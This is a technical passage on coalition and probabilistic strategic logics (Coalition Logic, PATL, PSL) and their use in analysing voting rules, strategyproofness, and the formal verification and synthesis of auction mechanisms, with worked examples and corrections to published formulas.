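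Some tables cannot come from any game. For example, the guard cannot be able to force {safe} while the intruder can force {in}. Pauly called a table playable if it meets five conditions, each of which corresponds to an axiom or rule of Coalition Logic. N stands for the set of all agents:

| Condition | Meaning | In Coalition Logic |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome monotonicity | whoever can force a set can force every larger set | from φ → ψ, infer [C]φ → [C]ψ |
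| Safety | every coalition can force the set of all outcomes | [C]⊤ |
| Liveness | no coalition can force the empty set | ¬[C]⊥ |
| Superadditivity | coalitions with no common member can combine their powers | [C]φ ∧ [D]ψ → [C ∪ D](φ ∧ ψ) |
| N-maximality | all agents together can force anything that is not ruled out | ¬[∅]¬φ → [N]φ |

These principles form a complete axiom system, meaning that every formula true in all models can be derived from them. For example, they imply that if C can force φ, then a disjoint coalition D cannot force ¬φ. If D could, then by superadditivity C and D together could force φ ∧ ¬φ, which contradicts liveness.

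According to Pauly's theorem, a table is playable if and only if some strategic game gives every coalition the powers in the table. A strategic game here consists of a set of strategies for each agent and a rule that assigns an outcome to each combination of strategies.

This is correct for finitely many outcomes but not in general. *Strategic Games and Truly Playable Effectivity Functions* (Goranko, Jamroga and Turrini, 2013) gives a counterexample with a single agent and outcomes 0, 1, 2 and so on. The agent can force exactly the infinite sets, and the empty coalition can force exactly the sets that leave out only finitely many numbers. This table meets all five conditions. But in a game with one agent, each strategy leads to one outcome, so the agent could force a set containing a single number, which the table does not allow.

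The repair is to require that E(∅) contain a smallest set, one that is a subset of all the others. In a game, this is the set of outcomes that can occur. The counterexample has no such set, because removing a number from any set in E(∅) leaves a smaller set that is also in E(∅). Goranko and colleagues call playable tables that meet this condition truly playable, and prove that these are exactly the tables that come from games. The axioms of Coalition Logic remain complete without any change, because the logic cannot distinguish playable from truly playable tables. Every finite playable table is also truly playable.

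The same tables can serve as models for more than one step. Goranko and Jamroga's *State and Path Coalition Effectivity Models for Logics of Multi-Player Games* defines separate effectivity functions for the long-term temporal operators. Tables can also speed up model checking. On an ordinary game structure, evaluating [C]φ means searching through the coalition's joint actions and the opponents' replies, which takes time exponential in the number of agents. With a table, the program looks the answer up. Hausmann, Humml and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Checking for the Alternating-Time μ-Calculus via Effectivity Frames*, convert game structures into tables before model checking and find that on large systems this often saves more time than the conversion takes.

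### Axioms when the outcome is uncertain

Some of these principles fail if chance is part of the transitions instead of being modelled as an agent called "lock". *Logics for Strategic Reasoning of Socially Interacting Rational Agents* notes that N-maximality presupposes a system without chance. In the two-door example, a break-in is possible, but the guard and the intruder together can bring one about only with probability 0.8, when the guard leaves the left door uncovered and the intruder tries it.

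A numerical version does hold. The notation [C]≥p φ abbreviates PATL's ⟨⟨C⟩⟩≥p X φ. All agents together can give φ probability at least d if and only if the empty coalition does not guarantee ¬φ with probability above 1 − d. Here the night is safe with probability at least 0.2 whatever anyone does, so all agents together can make it unsafe with probability at most 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

Under superadditivity, if C can guarantee φ with probability p and D can guarantee ψ with probability q, together they can guarantee both with probability at least p + q − 1. For example, two guarantees of 0.9 each leave at most a 0.2 chance that one of them fails, so both hold with probability at least 0.8. The coalitions cannot always guarantee both with probability pq. Naumov and Ros (2021) show this in *Strategic Coalitions in Stochastic Games* with a fair coin toss that no agent influences. Alice can guarantee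 tails with probability 1/2 and Bob can guarantee heads with probability 1/2, but they cannot get both.

Other valid principles are mainly about probability rather than coalitions. Suppose that all agents together can make "red, blue or green" true with probability p + q + r. Then they can make "red or blue" true with probability at least 2p, or "blue or green" with at least 2q, or "red or green" with at least 2r. This holds because every outcome that is red, blue or green belongs to at least two of the pairs, so the probabilities of the pairs add up to at least 2(p + q + r). A complete axiom system would have to cover all such facts about probability, so Naumov and Ros consider a simple extension of Pauly's axioms unlikely.

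They axiomatise a different notion. In their games with stochastic failures, [C]ₚφ means that C has a joint action that ensures the system survives the step with probability at least p, and that φ is certain if it survives. The axiom for combining two coalitions' powers uses the larger of their probabilities, because each coalition's action alone secures its own survival probability. Their system is complete, even for infinite sets of premises, as long as every coalition has a member. If the empty coalition is allowed, completeness for infinite sets of premises is impossible. The infinite list "survival is guaranteed with probability at least 0.9, 0.99, 0.999, …" implies survival with probability 1, but a proof can use only finitely many items, and no finite number of them implies it.

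No complete set of axioms appears to have been published for PATL's own next-step operator, that is, a short list of principles from which all its valid formulas follow. An algorithm can still decide which formulas are valid. The operator is also the basic operator of PAMC, the fixpoint logic that Zhang and colleagues study, and Song and colleagues proved that satisfiability is decidable for PAMC. A formula is valid exactly if its negation is unsatisfiable, so the same procedure can be used to test validity.

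For full PATL, even a complete axiom system with checkable proofs is impossible. With only the empty coalition, the logic amounts to PCTL, the older logic for Markov chains, and *The Satisfiability and Validity Problems for Probabilistic Computational Tree Logic are Highly Undecidable* (2025) settles whether PCTL is decidable, which was still open in 2024. "Highly" undecidable means that no program can even list the valid formulas, as it could with such an axiom system. Restricting the models to finite ones does not help, because the same paper reports that finite satisfiability is also undecidable. A program can search the finite models size by size for one that satisfies a formula, so if another program could list the formulas valid in all finite models, the two together would decide finite satisfiability.

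Other researchers have changed the table itself. *Stochastic Interpretation of Game Logic* (2014) replaces sets of outcomes with sets of probability distributions. In these terms, a guard who always covers the left door allows any probability of safety from 0.6 to 1, while one who covers it with probability 2/3 allows only 11/15. *Algebraic Properties of Stochastic Effectivity Functions* (2014) studies the mathematics of such tables, which serve as models for game logic, a logic that describes two-player games rather than coalitions. *Modal Extensions of Łukasiewicz Logic for Modeling Coalitional Power* (2014) uses degrees of truth instead. These are not probabilities, because the degree of "φ and ψ" depends only on the degrees of φ and ψ. The probability of a conjunction depends on more than the probabilities of its parts. Heads and tails on one fair coin each have probability 1/2 and never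 occur together, but heads on two independent fair coins occur together with probability 1/4.

### Three voters and a lottery

Ann, Bob and Carol each vote for red, blue or green. Under majority rule, a candidate with at least two votes wins, and if all three ballots differ, a fair lottery picks the winner. Under random dictatorship, a fair lottery draws one ballot and the candidate on it wins. A third rule, "unanimity or lottery", elects a candidate whom all three name and otherwise draws one of the three candidates at random. The table gives the greatest probability with which a group of voters can guarantee the election of red:

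| Voters acting together | Majority rule | Random dictatorship | Unanimity or lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| one | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| two | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

ATL can distinguish majority rule from the other two, but not those two from each other. With the lottery as an outside agent, only all three voters together can force anything under either rule. PATL can tell them apart by the power of two voters. For random dictatorship, the formulas are

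- ⟨⟨Ann⟩⟩≥1/3 X red and ¬⟨⟨Ann⟩⟩>1/3 X red,
- ⟨⟨Ann, Bob⟩⟩≥2/3 X red and ¬⟨⟨Ann, Bob⟩⟩>2/3 X red.

For majority rule, they are ¬⟨⟨Ann⟩⟩>0 X red and ⟨⟨Ann, Bob⟩⟩≥1 X red.

The zero for a single voter under majority rule is a worst case, in which the other two vote together for someone else. Against predicted opponents, as in Bulling and Jamroga's logic, a single voter can do better under majority rule than under random dictatorship. Suppose that only red and blue are standing and that Bob and Carol vote by tossing coins. If Ann votes for red, red wins with probability 3/4 under majority rule, since it loses only if both others choose blue. Under random dictatorship, red wins with probability 1/3 + 2/3 · 1/2 = 2/3.

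Chance also affects which results are stable. An outcome is in the core if no coalition can force a set of outcomes that all its members prefer to it. Let the voters rank the candidates as follows:

- Ann: red, blue, green
- Bob: blue, green, red
- Carol: green, red, blue

The core contains no candidate under majority rule, because Bob and Carol can replace red with green, Ann and Bob can replace green with blue, and Ann and Carol can replace blue with red.

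Under random dictatorship, the lottery that results when everybody votes for their favourite is in the core, in the sense of expected payoffs. Suppose each voter gets 1 for their first choice, u for the second and 0 for the third, with u between 0 and 1. The lottery then gives each voter (1 + u)/3. Two voters who deviate control two thirds of the draw, but the third can vote for the last choice of either one, so each of the two is sure only of the payoff from the pair's two ballots. Any candidate gives two voters at most 1 + u in total, so their guaranteed payoffs add up to at most 2(1 + u)/3, which they already get from the lottery. They therefore cannot both be sure of gaining. Neither can all three voters, because every candidate gives them the same total, and a single voter who deviates is sure of only 1/3.

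### Gibbard's theorem

A voting rule is strategyproof if no voter can gain by misstating their preferences. Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if at least three candidates can win and the rule involves no chance, only a dictatorship is strategyproof. Random dictatorship, which draws one ballot by lottery and elects its first choice, is strategyproof without giving all the power to one person. A voter whose ballot is drawn does best to have named their favourite, and a ballot that isn't drawn makes no difference. Belardinelli and colleagues mention avoiding this kind of result as one reason to use randomness in social choice.

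Allan Gibbard's 1977 theorem shows how few voting rules that use chance are strategyproof. These rules turn voters' rankings into a lottery over candidates, and one is strategyproof if an honest ranking gives a voter the highest expected payoff under every payoff scale that fits that ranking. Gibbard proved that every strategyproof rule is equivalent to drawing one rule at random from a fixed collection. Each rule in the collection is either unilateral, meaning it depends on one voter's ballot alone, or duple, meaning it can elect only one of two candidates fixed in advance.

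For example, we can draw two of the three candidates at random and hold a majority vote between them. This is strategyproof, but a candidate whom everybody ranks first is left out, and so loses, with probability 1/3. A natural requirement is unanimity, meaning that such a candidate always wins. Every rule in the collection must then satisfy unanimity too. Duple rules cannot, because under each of them some candidate can never win. A unilateral rule that depends on Ann's ballot must always elect Ann's favourite, since the others' ballots make no difference and might have agreed with hers. With three or more candidates, the only strategyproof and unanimous rules are therefore random dictatorships, though the voters' ballots may have unequal chances of being drawn.

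A drawback of random dictatorship is that if the voters have different favourites but share a second choice, it never elects this compromise candidate.

### Why strategyproofness needs PSL

Majority rule with a lottery for ties is not strategyproof. Suppose Ann ranks red first, blue second and green third, with payoffs 1, u and 0, while Bob votes for blue and Carol for green. If Ann votes for red, the three colours tie and her expected payoff is (1 + u)/3. If she votes for blue, blue wins and she gets u. She therefore does better by voting for blue whenever u is above 1/2.

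A formula stating that Ann can never gain in this way must compare two probabilities that both depend on how Bob and Carol vote. The obstacles in PATL are the same as for Nash equilibrium. PATL formulas can compare probabilities only with constants, and they cannot keep Bob's and Carol's ballots fixed while Ann changes hers. The formula ⟨⟨Ann⟩⟩≥1/3 X red is true of random dictatorship, but it means only that Ann has some ballot that guarantees red a probability of at least 1/3, not that her honest ballot is always best.

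PSL can make the comparison, and it does not need to know u. Ann's expected payoff is

P(red) + u · P(blue) = (1 − u) · P(red) + u · P(red or blue).

An honest ballot is therefore best for every u exactly if no other ballot gives a higher probability of red or a higher probability of "red or blue". Let the subscripts list the strategies of Ann, Bob and Carol in that order, and let honest(h) abbreviate ∀y∀z P_{h,y,z}(X voted_{Ann,red}) = 1. The formula is

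∀h∀x∀y∀z (honest(h) → (P_{x,y,z}(X red) ≤ P_{h,y,z}(X red) ∧ P_{x,y,z}(X (red ∨ blue)) ≤ P_{h,y,z}(X (red ∨ blue)))).

This condition covers only Ann with this one ranking, while full strategyproofness requires it for every voter and every ranking. It holds for random dictatorship but fails for majority rule, because voting for blue in the example raises the probability of "red or blue" from 2/3 to 1. Incentive compatibility in auctions is defined by the same comparison with payments added.

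### Formulas for voting in rounds

Belardinelli and colleagues use PATL and PATL* rather than PSL partly because model checking PSL takes more computation. Their 2024 paper describes iterative voting, in which voters may revise their votes after each round until nobody objects. In each state, votedₐ,ₜ means that agent a last voted for candidate t, prefₐ,ₜ means that t is a's favourite, and choiceₜ means that t is the current winner. A lottery breaks ties. The paper gives a formula and an English explanation for each of stability, dictatorship and anonymity, but in all three cases the formula does not match the explanation.

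**Stability.** The formula ⟨⟨Ag⟩⟩≥c ⋁ₜ FG choiceₜ, where Ag is the set of all agents, means that if all the voters cooperate, they can ensure with probability at least c that some candidate is eventually chosen and stays chosen. The accompanying explanation leaves out the cooperation and describes this as an outcome that occurs with probability c. Three voters can always ensure it by voting for red in every round, so the formula is true even if actual voters would never settle.

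Suppose that Ann ranks red first and blue second, Bob ranks blue first and red second, and both value their second choice above 1/2. Carol wants green and always votes for it. In the first round, all three vote for their favourites and the lottery decides. If Ann and Bob each expect the other to stay, Ann does best to switch to blue and Bob to red. If both switch at once, the ballots still differ, and both want to switch back. If they keep revising together, this repeats forever, and because the lottery draws a new winner every round, the probability that one candidate stays chosen is 0. If they revise one at a time, Ann's switch makes blue the winner and nobody wants to change again. If Ann and Bob each toss a coin every round to decide whether to revise, exactly one of them switches with probability 1/2. They therefore settle within three rounds with probability 7/8, and eventually with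 probability 1.

A correct formula needs this behaviour in the model. If the voters' available actions are restricted to the revisions they would actually make, the formula is

⟨⟨∅⟩⟩≥c ⋁ₜ FG choiceₜ,

which means that the vote settles with probability at least c however the voters use any freedom they have left. Without the restriction, ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ is too strict, because voters could change their votes forever out of spite.

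**Dictatorship.** The paper expresses the absence of a dictator as

⋀ₐ ¬⟨⟨a⟩⟩≥1 G ⋀ₜ (prefₐ,ₜ → choiceₜ),

meaning that no agent a can make sure that a's favourite is always the winner. "Always" includes the starting state. If no votes have been cast there, every voter has a favourite but no candidate is chosen, so the condition after G fails immediately. The formula is then true even of a rule that elects whomever Ann names.

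Starting one step later, with XG instead of G, removes this problem but leaves two others. If a rule always elects red, every voter who prefers red counts as a dictator, although none of them has any influence. It is better to require that a dictator can force each candidate in turn. Probability 1 is also too demanding. If Ann's ballot is drawn with probability 0.99 in every round, she is close to being a dictator, but the chance that her candidate wins a hundred rounds in a row is only 0.37, and the chance that her candidate always wins is 0. Lowering the threshold therefore does not help unless G goes too. For a single round, a formula that avoids all three problems is

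⋀ₐ ¬⋀ₜ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩>d X choiceₜ.

It means that no agent can force the election of whichever candidate they choose with probability above d. With three voters and d = 1/3, majority rule, random dictatorship and the rule that always elects red satisfy this condition, but the lottery that favours Ann does not.

**Anonymity.** The printed formula is about staying ignorant where the explanation is about finding out, and the earlier formula for Bob and Ann's secret ballot corrects this. But that version also goes wrong at the start. Before the vote, Bob knows that Ann has not voted for red, which already counts as knowing whether she did, so the formula is false of every election. Dropping the part about knowing that Ann did not vote for a candidate solves this and leaves

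¬⟨⟨Bob⟩⟩≥2/3 F ⋁ₜ K_Bob voted_{Ann,t}.

This is still too weak, because the operator treats Ann and Carol as Bob's opponents. Take a majority vote between red and blue in which only the winner is announced. If Bob votes for blue and red wins, he knows that Ann voted for red. The formula is nevertheless true, since Ann and Carol can keep Bob in the dark by voting differently from each other. A secret ballot should protect Ann however she and the others vote, so the empty coalition belongs in the operator:

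⟨⟨∅⟩⟩<2/3 F ⋁ₜ K_Bob voted_{Ann,t}.

The majority vote fails this test. Random dictatorship passes if Bob does not learn whose ballot was drawn, because red may have won on Carol's ballot alone. But if he voted for blue and at first thought each of the others equally likely to vote either way, a win for red raises his credence that Ann voted for red from 1/2 to 3/4. K does not capture this change, but the credence operators of Jamroga and colleagues would.

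What social choice theorists call anonymity is a different property: the result must not depend on who cast which ballot. PSL can express this for Ann and Bob by exchanging their strategies:

∀x∀y∀z P_{x,y,z}(X red) = P_{y,x,z}(X red),

with a similar formula for each candidate and each pair of voters. Suppose that Ann chairs the committee and her candidate wins whenever all three ballots differ. If Ann votes for red, Bob for blue and Carol for green, red wins, but if Ann and Bob exchange ballots, blue wins, so the formula is false. The effectivity function does not reveal Ann's advantage. One voter can still force nothing and any two can force everything, exactly as under a majority rule that breaks ties by lottery.

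## Can auctions and other mechanisms be verified?

A mechanism is a set of rules that turns agents' actions into a collective choice and payments. Auctions are the standard example. As in voting, participants may gain by misstating their preferences. Whether a bidder gains this way depends on how the others bid, and their bids depend on how much each wants the item, which only that bidder knows.

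Bayesian mechanism design treats this uncertainty as random. Each agent has a private type, which determines how much each possible choice is worth to it. The types are drawn at random from a distribution that everybody knows, called the prior. An agent's utility is its value for the selected choice minus its payment.

### A first-price auction by hand

Ann and Bob bid for one item. Each independently has a high or low type with equal probability, and the item is worth 2 to an agent with a high type and 0 to one with a low type. Each submits a sealed bid of 0, 1 or 2. The higher bidder wins and pays their own bid, and a fair coin breaks ties.

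Suppose that high types bid 1 and low types bid 0. Ann's expected utility depends on how much is already known:

- **Ex post**, when both types are known, Ann expects 0.5 if both are high, because she wins the coin toss half the time and then gains 2 − 1. She gets 1 if only she is high, and 0 if she is low.
- **Interim**, when Ann knows only her own type, she expects (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75 if it is high and 0 if it is low.
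- **Ex ante**, before she knows even that, she expects 0.375.

Ann bids at the interim stage. If her type is high, her options are:

| Ann's bid | Bob is high and bids 1 | Bob is low and bids 0 | Interim utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Bidding 1 is best. A low type gets 0 by bidding 0 and loses money on average by bidding more. The same holds for Bob, so these strategies form a Bayesian-Nash equilibrium, in which no type of any agent can raise its interim utility by changing its own strategy.

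An ex post equilibrium is stricter, because the strategies must remain best responses for every combination of types, as if the agents knew them all. The strategies above only just meet this condition, because a high Ann expects a payoff of 1 against a low Bob whether she bids 0 or 1. If the item were worth 1.8 to a high type, bidding 1 would still be her Bayesian-Nash choice, with an expected payoff of 0.6 against 0.45 for bidding 0. But if she knew that Bob was low, she would bid 0 and expect 0.9 instead of 0.8.

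A mechanism is Bayesian incentive compatible if honesty is a Bayesian-Nash equilibrium. The first-price auction does not meet this condition. If Ann has the high value and both she and Bob bid their true values, she earns 0, because she pays what the item is worth to her. If she bids 1 instead, she wins when Bob's value is low and earns 0.5 on average. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the loser's bid, so Ann's bid affects whether she wins but not the price she pays. Bidding honestly is therefore best for her whatever Bob does, so the auction is strategyproof.

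### The auction in PSL

*Formal Verification of Bayesian Mechanisms* (Mittelmann, Maubert and colleagues, 2022) turns such calculations into formulas of PSL, the logic with named strategies and probability terms. It represents a mechanism as a stochastic system in which every play must reach a terminal state, marked "ter", whose labels give the choice and the payments. The auction above needs seven states: a starting state and one terminal state for each combination of winner (Ann or Bob) and price (0, 1 or 2). A tie leads to each of two terminal states with probability 1/2.

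The types do not appear in the system. Instead, each agent has one strategy variable per type, say x_H and x_L for Ann and y_H and y_L for Bob. Ann's ex post utility when she is high and Bob is low is then

E_Ann(H,L) = 2 · P(F "Ann wins for 0") + 1 · P(F "Ann wins for 1") + 0 · P(F "Ann wins for 2"),

where all three probabilities assume that Ann plays x_H and Bob plays y_L. Her interim utility is a weighted sum of such terms, with weights from the prior:

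E_Ann(H) = ½ · E_Ann(H,H) + ½ · E_Ann(H,L).

The ex ante utility averages once more over Ann's own types. The general formula for a Bayesian-Nash equilibrium is

BNE(s) = ⋀ₐ,θ ∀t (Eₐ(s with t for a's strategy at type θ, θ) ≤ Eₐ(s, θ)),

with one inequality for each agent a and each type θ of that agent. In the example there are four.

This encoding hides Bob's type from Ann without any uniformity condition, because x_H and x_L depend only on her own type and the starting state reveals nothing about his. It works less well for auctions with several rounds of sealed bids, because strategies here may depend on the whole state, so a state that records Bob's first bid reveals it to Ann. The translation of PSL into statements about real numbers could include uniformity conditions, but Mittelmann and colleagues do not use them.

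They also define an equilibrium in terms of ex ante utility, which coincides with the Bayesian-Nash equilibrium if every type has positive probability. An agent's ex ante utility is the average of its interim utilities, weighted by the probability of each type. Because the agent chooses a strategy for each type separately, it can improve one interim utility without changing the others, and this raises the average.

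### Implementation and willingness to take part

A social choice function describes the outcome a designer wants for each combination of types, possibly as a lottery. A mechanism implements the function if some equilibrium produces exactly these outcomes. In PSL, this is

∃s (BNE(s) ∧ "for all types, each outcome has the probability that the function prescribes").

The first-price auction implements the rule "a high type gets the item for 1, a coin decides if the types are equal, and low types pay nothing". But it has a second equilibrium, in which everybody bids 0. A high type then expects 1 from the coin toss, and would also get 1 by bidding 1 and winning for certain. So the auction also implements the rule "toss a coin and give the item away". The seller expects 0.75 in the first equilibrium and nothing in the second, and the bidders prefer the second. A seller who cannot choose the equilibrium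 needs the stronger formula, which requires every s that satisfies BNE(s) to produce the desired outcomes.

Building the first equilibrium's bids into the rules makes honest reporting an equilibrium. Ann and Bob now report "high" or "low", and the auctioneer bids 1 on behalf of a bidder who reports high and 0 for one who reports low. A high type expects 0.75 from an honest report and 0.5 from a false one, and a low type expects 0 from an honest report and −0.75 from a false one, so neither gains by lying. By the revelation principle, which generalizes this argument, an incentive-compatible mechanism that asks agents for their types can achieve whatever any mechanism achieves in a Bayesian-Nash equilibrium.

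Individual rationality means that no agent does worse by taking part than by staying away, which gives utility 0. It usually refers to the interim stage, when agents know their own type and decide whether to join. The auction above satisfies it, since high types expect utility 0.75 and low types expect 0. An entry fee of 0.1 would violate it. Ann would still expect 0.275 ex ante, before learning her type, but if her type were low she would expect −0.1 and stay away.

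The formula for this is ∃s (BNE(s) ∧ ⋀ₐ,θ Eₐ(s, θ) ≥ 0), together with the condition on outcomes if the designer has a particular function in mind. The version that Mittelmann and colleagues print goes wrong because it tests the utilities in the terminal state, where the outcome is already fixed. If Ann has won for 1, it requires that outcome to give even a low type of Ann non-negative utility, although a low Ann would never have bid 1. The printed formula is therefore false for the first-price auction. Evaluating the utilities in the starting state solves the problem.

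### Three published cases

The "buy-it-now or take-a-chance" auction combines a fixed price with a lottery. Each bidder first decides whether to buy at a high price r. If only one bidder chooses to buy, that bidder gets the item for r. If several do, they compete in a second-price auction that starts at r. If nobody does, all bidders submit bids, and one of the h highest bidders is chosen at random. That bidder wins if their bid reaches a lower reserve price r′, and pays the larger of r′ and the (h+1)th highest bid.

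Suppose there are two bidders with values from 0 to 10, r = 4, h = 2 and r′ = 0. If the other bidder will take a chance, a bidder with value v gains v − 4 by buying and v/2 on average by taking a chance too. These are equal at v = 8, so in equilibrium bidders with values above 8 buy and the others take a chance. Mittelmann and colleagues quote a result from the economics literature that such a threshold equilibrium exists and is the only symmetric one, and state that it satisfies BNE. However, their equation for the threshold uses the highest possible value where it should use the bidder's own value. Here it would give a threshold of 9, but a bidder with value 8.5 would then do better by buying than by taking a chance.

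Their transition rules also contain a mistake that a model checker could find. The lottery takes place only if some bid reaches r, and the item stays unsold only if all bids are below r′. If the highest bid lies in between, neither rule applies and the auction stays in the same state forever. In the example, this happens whenever both values are below 4. The formula ∀s P_s(F ter) = 1, which expresses that the auction always ends, is false under the printed rules.

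In a Dutch auction, the price starts high and falls until a bidder accepts it. Mittelmann and colleagues state that this auction implements the function in which the bidder with the highest value wins and pays that value in full. This conflicts with the first-price example. If the price falls from 2 to 1 to 0, a high type who accepts at 2 earns 0, while one who waits until 1 earns 0.5 on average, even if a high opponent accepts at 2. Paying one's full value is therefore not an equilibrium. The Dutch auction does reproduce the first-price equilibrium in which high types wait until the price is 1. The mistake probably comes from confusing the highest bid, which the winner pays, with the highest value.

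The third case is the dAGVA mechanism, which d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet published in 1979, the same year as Arrow's version. It makes the choice with the greatest total reported value, then pays each agent the total value that the others can expect, given that agent's report. The agents split the cost of these payments so that the payments add up to zero. An agent's own value plus the payment equals the expected total value for everybody, so reporting honestly is best on average.

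Suppose a town is deciding whether to build a street lamp. Ann values it at 3 or 1 with equal probability, and Bob, whose bedroom it would light up, values it at −2. The town builds the lamp if the total value is positive, so only if Ann reports 3. Ann is charged 2, Bob's loss from the lamp, if she reports 3, and 0 if she reports 1. Bob receives 1.5, Ann's expected value from the town's decision, and Ann pays this amount as well.

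| Ann's true value | Reports 3 | Reports 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 − 2 − 1.5 = −0.5 | −1.5 |
| 1 | 1 − 2 − 1.5 = −2.5 | −1.5 |

Honesty is Ann's best choice in both rows, but she loses either way and would rather not take part. The mechanism is therefore incentive compatible but not individually rational. Mittelmann and colleagues say without restriction that it is not individually rational, but this depends on the setting. If Ann and Bob use dAGVA to allocate the item from the auction above, a high type expects 1.25 and a low type 0.25, so both types would want to take part.

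### Truth values between −1 and 1

Early logical work on mechanisms left out probability. In 2003, Pauly and Wooldridge argued for using ATL and listed what it lacked, above all preferences and equilibria. *Strategic Reasoning in Automated Mechanism Design* (Maubert, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2021) fills these gaps with a quantitative version of Strategy Logic, in which a formula has a value between −1 and 1 instead of being true or false. Prices and utilities, scaled to this range, serve as atomic formulas. Negation changes the sign, "and" takes the smaller value, "or" takes the larger, ∃ takes the greatest value over all strategies, and F ("eventually") takes the greatest value over time.

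For example, the value of the formula F(ter ∧ util_Ann) is Ann's final utility. The conjunction takes the smaller of its two values. Until the auction ends, "ter" is −1, so the conjunction is −1. Afterwards "ter" is 1, so the conjunction equals Ann's utility. Checking for a Nash equilibrium then means comparing the formula's value when Ann follows her strategy with its value when she deviates.

This approach puts private information into the model, with one starting state for each combination of types. Each agent knows its own type but may be unable to tell apart states that differ only in the other agents' types, depending on what it knows about them. The operator Kₐ takes the smallest value of a formula over all the states that agent a cannot tell apart from the current one. This can express how much bidders know about each other. In one revenue benchmark, each bidder contributes the highest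 value that they are sure somebody has, and the benchmark is the second highest of these numbers. If Ann's value is 2 and Bob's is 0, Ann contributes 2 because she knows her own value. If Bob knows nothing about Ann's value, he contributes 0 and the benchmark is 0. If he knows that her value is 2, he contributes 2 and the benchmark is 2.

Because Kₐ takes the worst case, not an average, it cannot replace the prior or express the interim utility of 0.75 in the first-price auction. In return, model checking is only PSPACE-complete for deterministic memoryless strategies. Maubert and colleagues use the logic to express strategyproofness, individual rationality, efficiency (the choice maximises total value), budget balance and Pareto optimality (nobody can gain unless somebody else loses). *Formally Reasoning about Strategies in Mechanisms* (Mittelmann, 2022) reports the same complexity for a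 variant with natural strategies, the short lists of rules introduced earlier. The variant's designers tried it out on repeated auctions for advertising keywords.

### Generating a mechanism from its specification

The quantitative logic can also be used to design mechanisms. In *Automated Synthesis of Mechanisms*, Mittelmann, Maubert and colleagues search for a game structure that maximizes the value of a given formula. This problem is undecidable in general, but it becomes decidable if the basic facts can only take values from a given finite set and either the number of actions has a fixed bound or the agents take turns.

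For such cases, a formula can have only finitely many values. The algorithm goes through these values from highest to lowest, checking for each one whether any game structure reaches it. The first structure it finds is an optimal mechanism. If no mechanism can satisfy the specification completely, the algorithm returns one that comes closest.

Their example in *(Logic-based) Automated Mechanism Design*, a 2024 talk by Mittelmann, Maubert and colleagues, is the Japanese auction, in which the price rises step by step until a single bidder remains. The specification has a handful of rules, such as these:

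- The price starts at 0 and rises by a fixed step as long as the item is unsold.
- A bidder wins if they are the only one still bidding, and pays the current price.
- For every combination of types, some Nash equilibrium leads to an efficient outcome.

Some game structure fully satisfies all the rules, but the algorithm's running time is a tower of exponentials whose height is one more than the number of nested blocks of strategy quantifiers. The last rule has two blocks ("there are strategies such that for every deviation"), so the algorithm runs in triply exponential time (3-EXPTIME). That last rule also concerns equilibria among agents who know each other's types, so it guarantees less than a Bayesian designer would want.

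Synthesis assumes that agents remember the whole history, because it is undecidable for memoryless strategies even under the two restrictions. Verification assumes memoryless agents, so a synthesized mechanism may fail verification if its equilibrium relies on memory. The journal article *Formal verification and synthesis of mechanisms for social choice* (Mittelmann, Maubert and colleagues, 2025) covers both procedures but still does not include chance. Synthesis from PSL formulas remains future work.

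Economists and computer scientists have a separate tradition of designing Bayesian mechanisms by optimisation. For finitely many types, the conditions for incentive compatibility and individual rationality are linear inequalities in the probabilities and payments, so a solver can search for the mechanism with the highest revenue. For Ann and Bob, revenue is highest when the seller offers the item at a price of 2 and tosses a coin if both accept. High types are indifferent between accepting and refusing. If they accept, the seller expects 2 · 3/4 = 1.5, twice the revenue of the first-price equilibrium. No individually rational mechanism can earn more, since the item is worth 1.5 on average to whoever values it most. This method optimises one kind of objective for one-round mechanisms, while the logical specification may also prescribe how the rounds proceed.

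### Auctions that recruit their own bidders

In all these models, the set of bidders is fixed. In a diffusion auction, the seller pays buyers to invite their friends, since buyers otherwise have no reason to bring in competitors. *Formal Verification of Diffusion Auctions* (Galimullin, Mittelmann and Perrussel, 2025) proposes a logic for several sellers who compete in this way. Its central formula [σ₁:β₁, σ₂:β₂]φ means that φ is true after seller σ₁ has paid buyer β₁ and seller σ₂ has paid buyer β₂ to invite all their friends. Unlike the strategic logics described so far, the formula changes the model, because the payments alter the budgets and the invitations add links to the network.

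In one example, a seller has a budget of 5 and the best bid is 2, so selling now would leave the seller with 7. If the seller instead pays one buyer 5 to invite a friend who bids 9, the total rises to 9. Another buyer further along the network would bid even more, but the seller has no money left for a second round of invitations.

With two sellers, the invitations become a game. In another example, each seller starts with a total of 2 and a budget of 1, enough for one invitation. Together they can choose invitations that raise the first seller's total to 3 and the second's to 4. These choices are not a Nash equilibrium, because the first seller could instead pay a buyer who knows the second seller's best customer, win that customer and reach 4.

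To express a one-step equilibrium, Galimullin and colleagues list every alternative invitation for each seller and require that none increases the seller's total. As printed, the formula also requires every alternative to be possible, so it is false whenever some buyer is out of a seller's reach, which is exactly when invitations are useful. The operator [ ], which ignores impossible invitations, gives the intended meaning.

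Model checking for this logic is in P, but becomes PSPACE-complete when the logic includes an operator for what a coalition of sellers can achieve whatever the others do. Deciding whether all sellers together can reach a goal by some sequence of invitations is NP-complete. The complexity is this low because the model has no chance events or hidden types, and its buyers do not act strategically. They accept the higher payment and, in the examples, pay their full value for the item. The logic can therefore analyse competition among sellers, but not whether buyers will reveal what they know, which is the starting question of Bayesian mechanism design.

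### Finite types and long formulas

Every method so far needs a finite system, and PSL also needs a finite set of types. Auction theory usually lets values and bids be any number in a range, and rounding them can change the result. For example, the first-price equilibrium above depends on bids being whole numbers. If Ann could bid 0.1, she would still beat a low Bob and would expect ½ · 1.9 = 0.95, more than the 0.75 from bidding 1. If any bid is allowed, a high type has to randomise. In equilibrium, a high type bids at most b with probability b/(2 − b), for b from 0 to 1, and expects 1. A finite grid can only approximate this, so verifying a property of the grid version gives evidence about the original auction but doesn't prove the property there.

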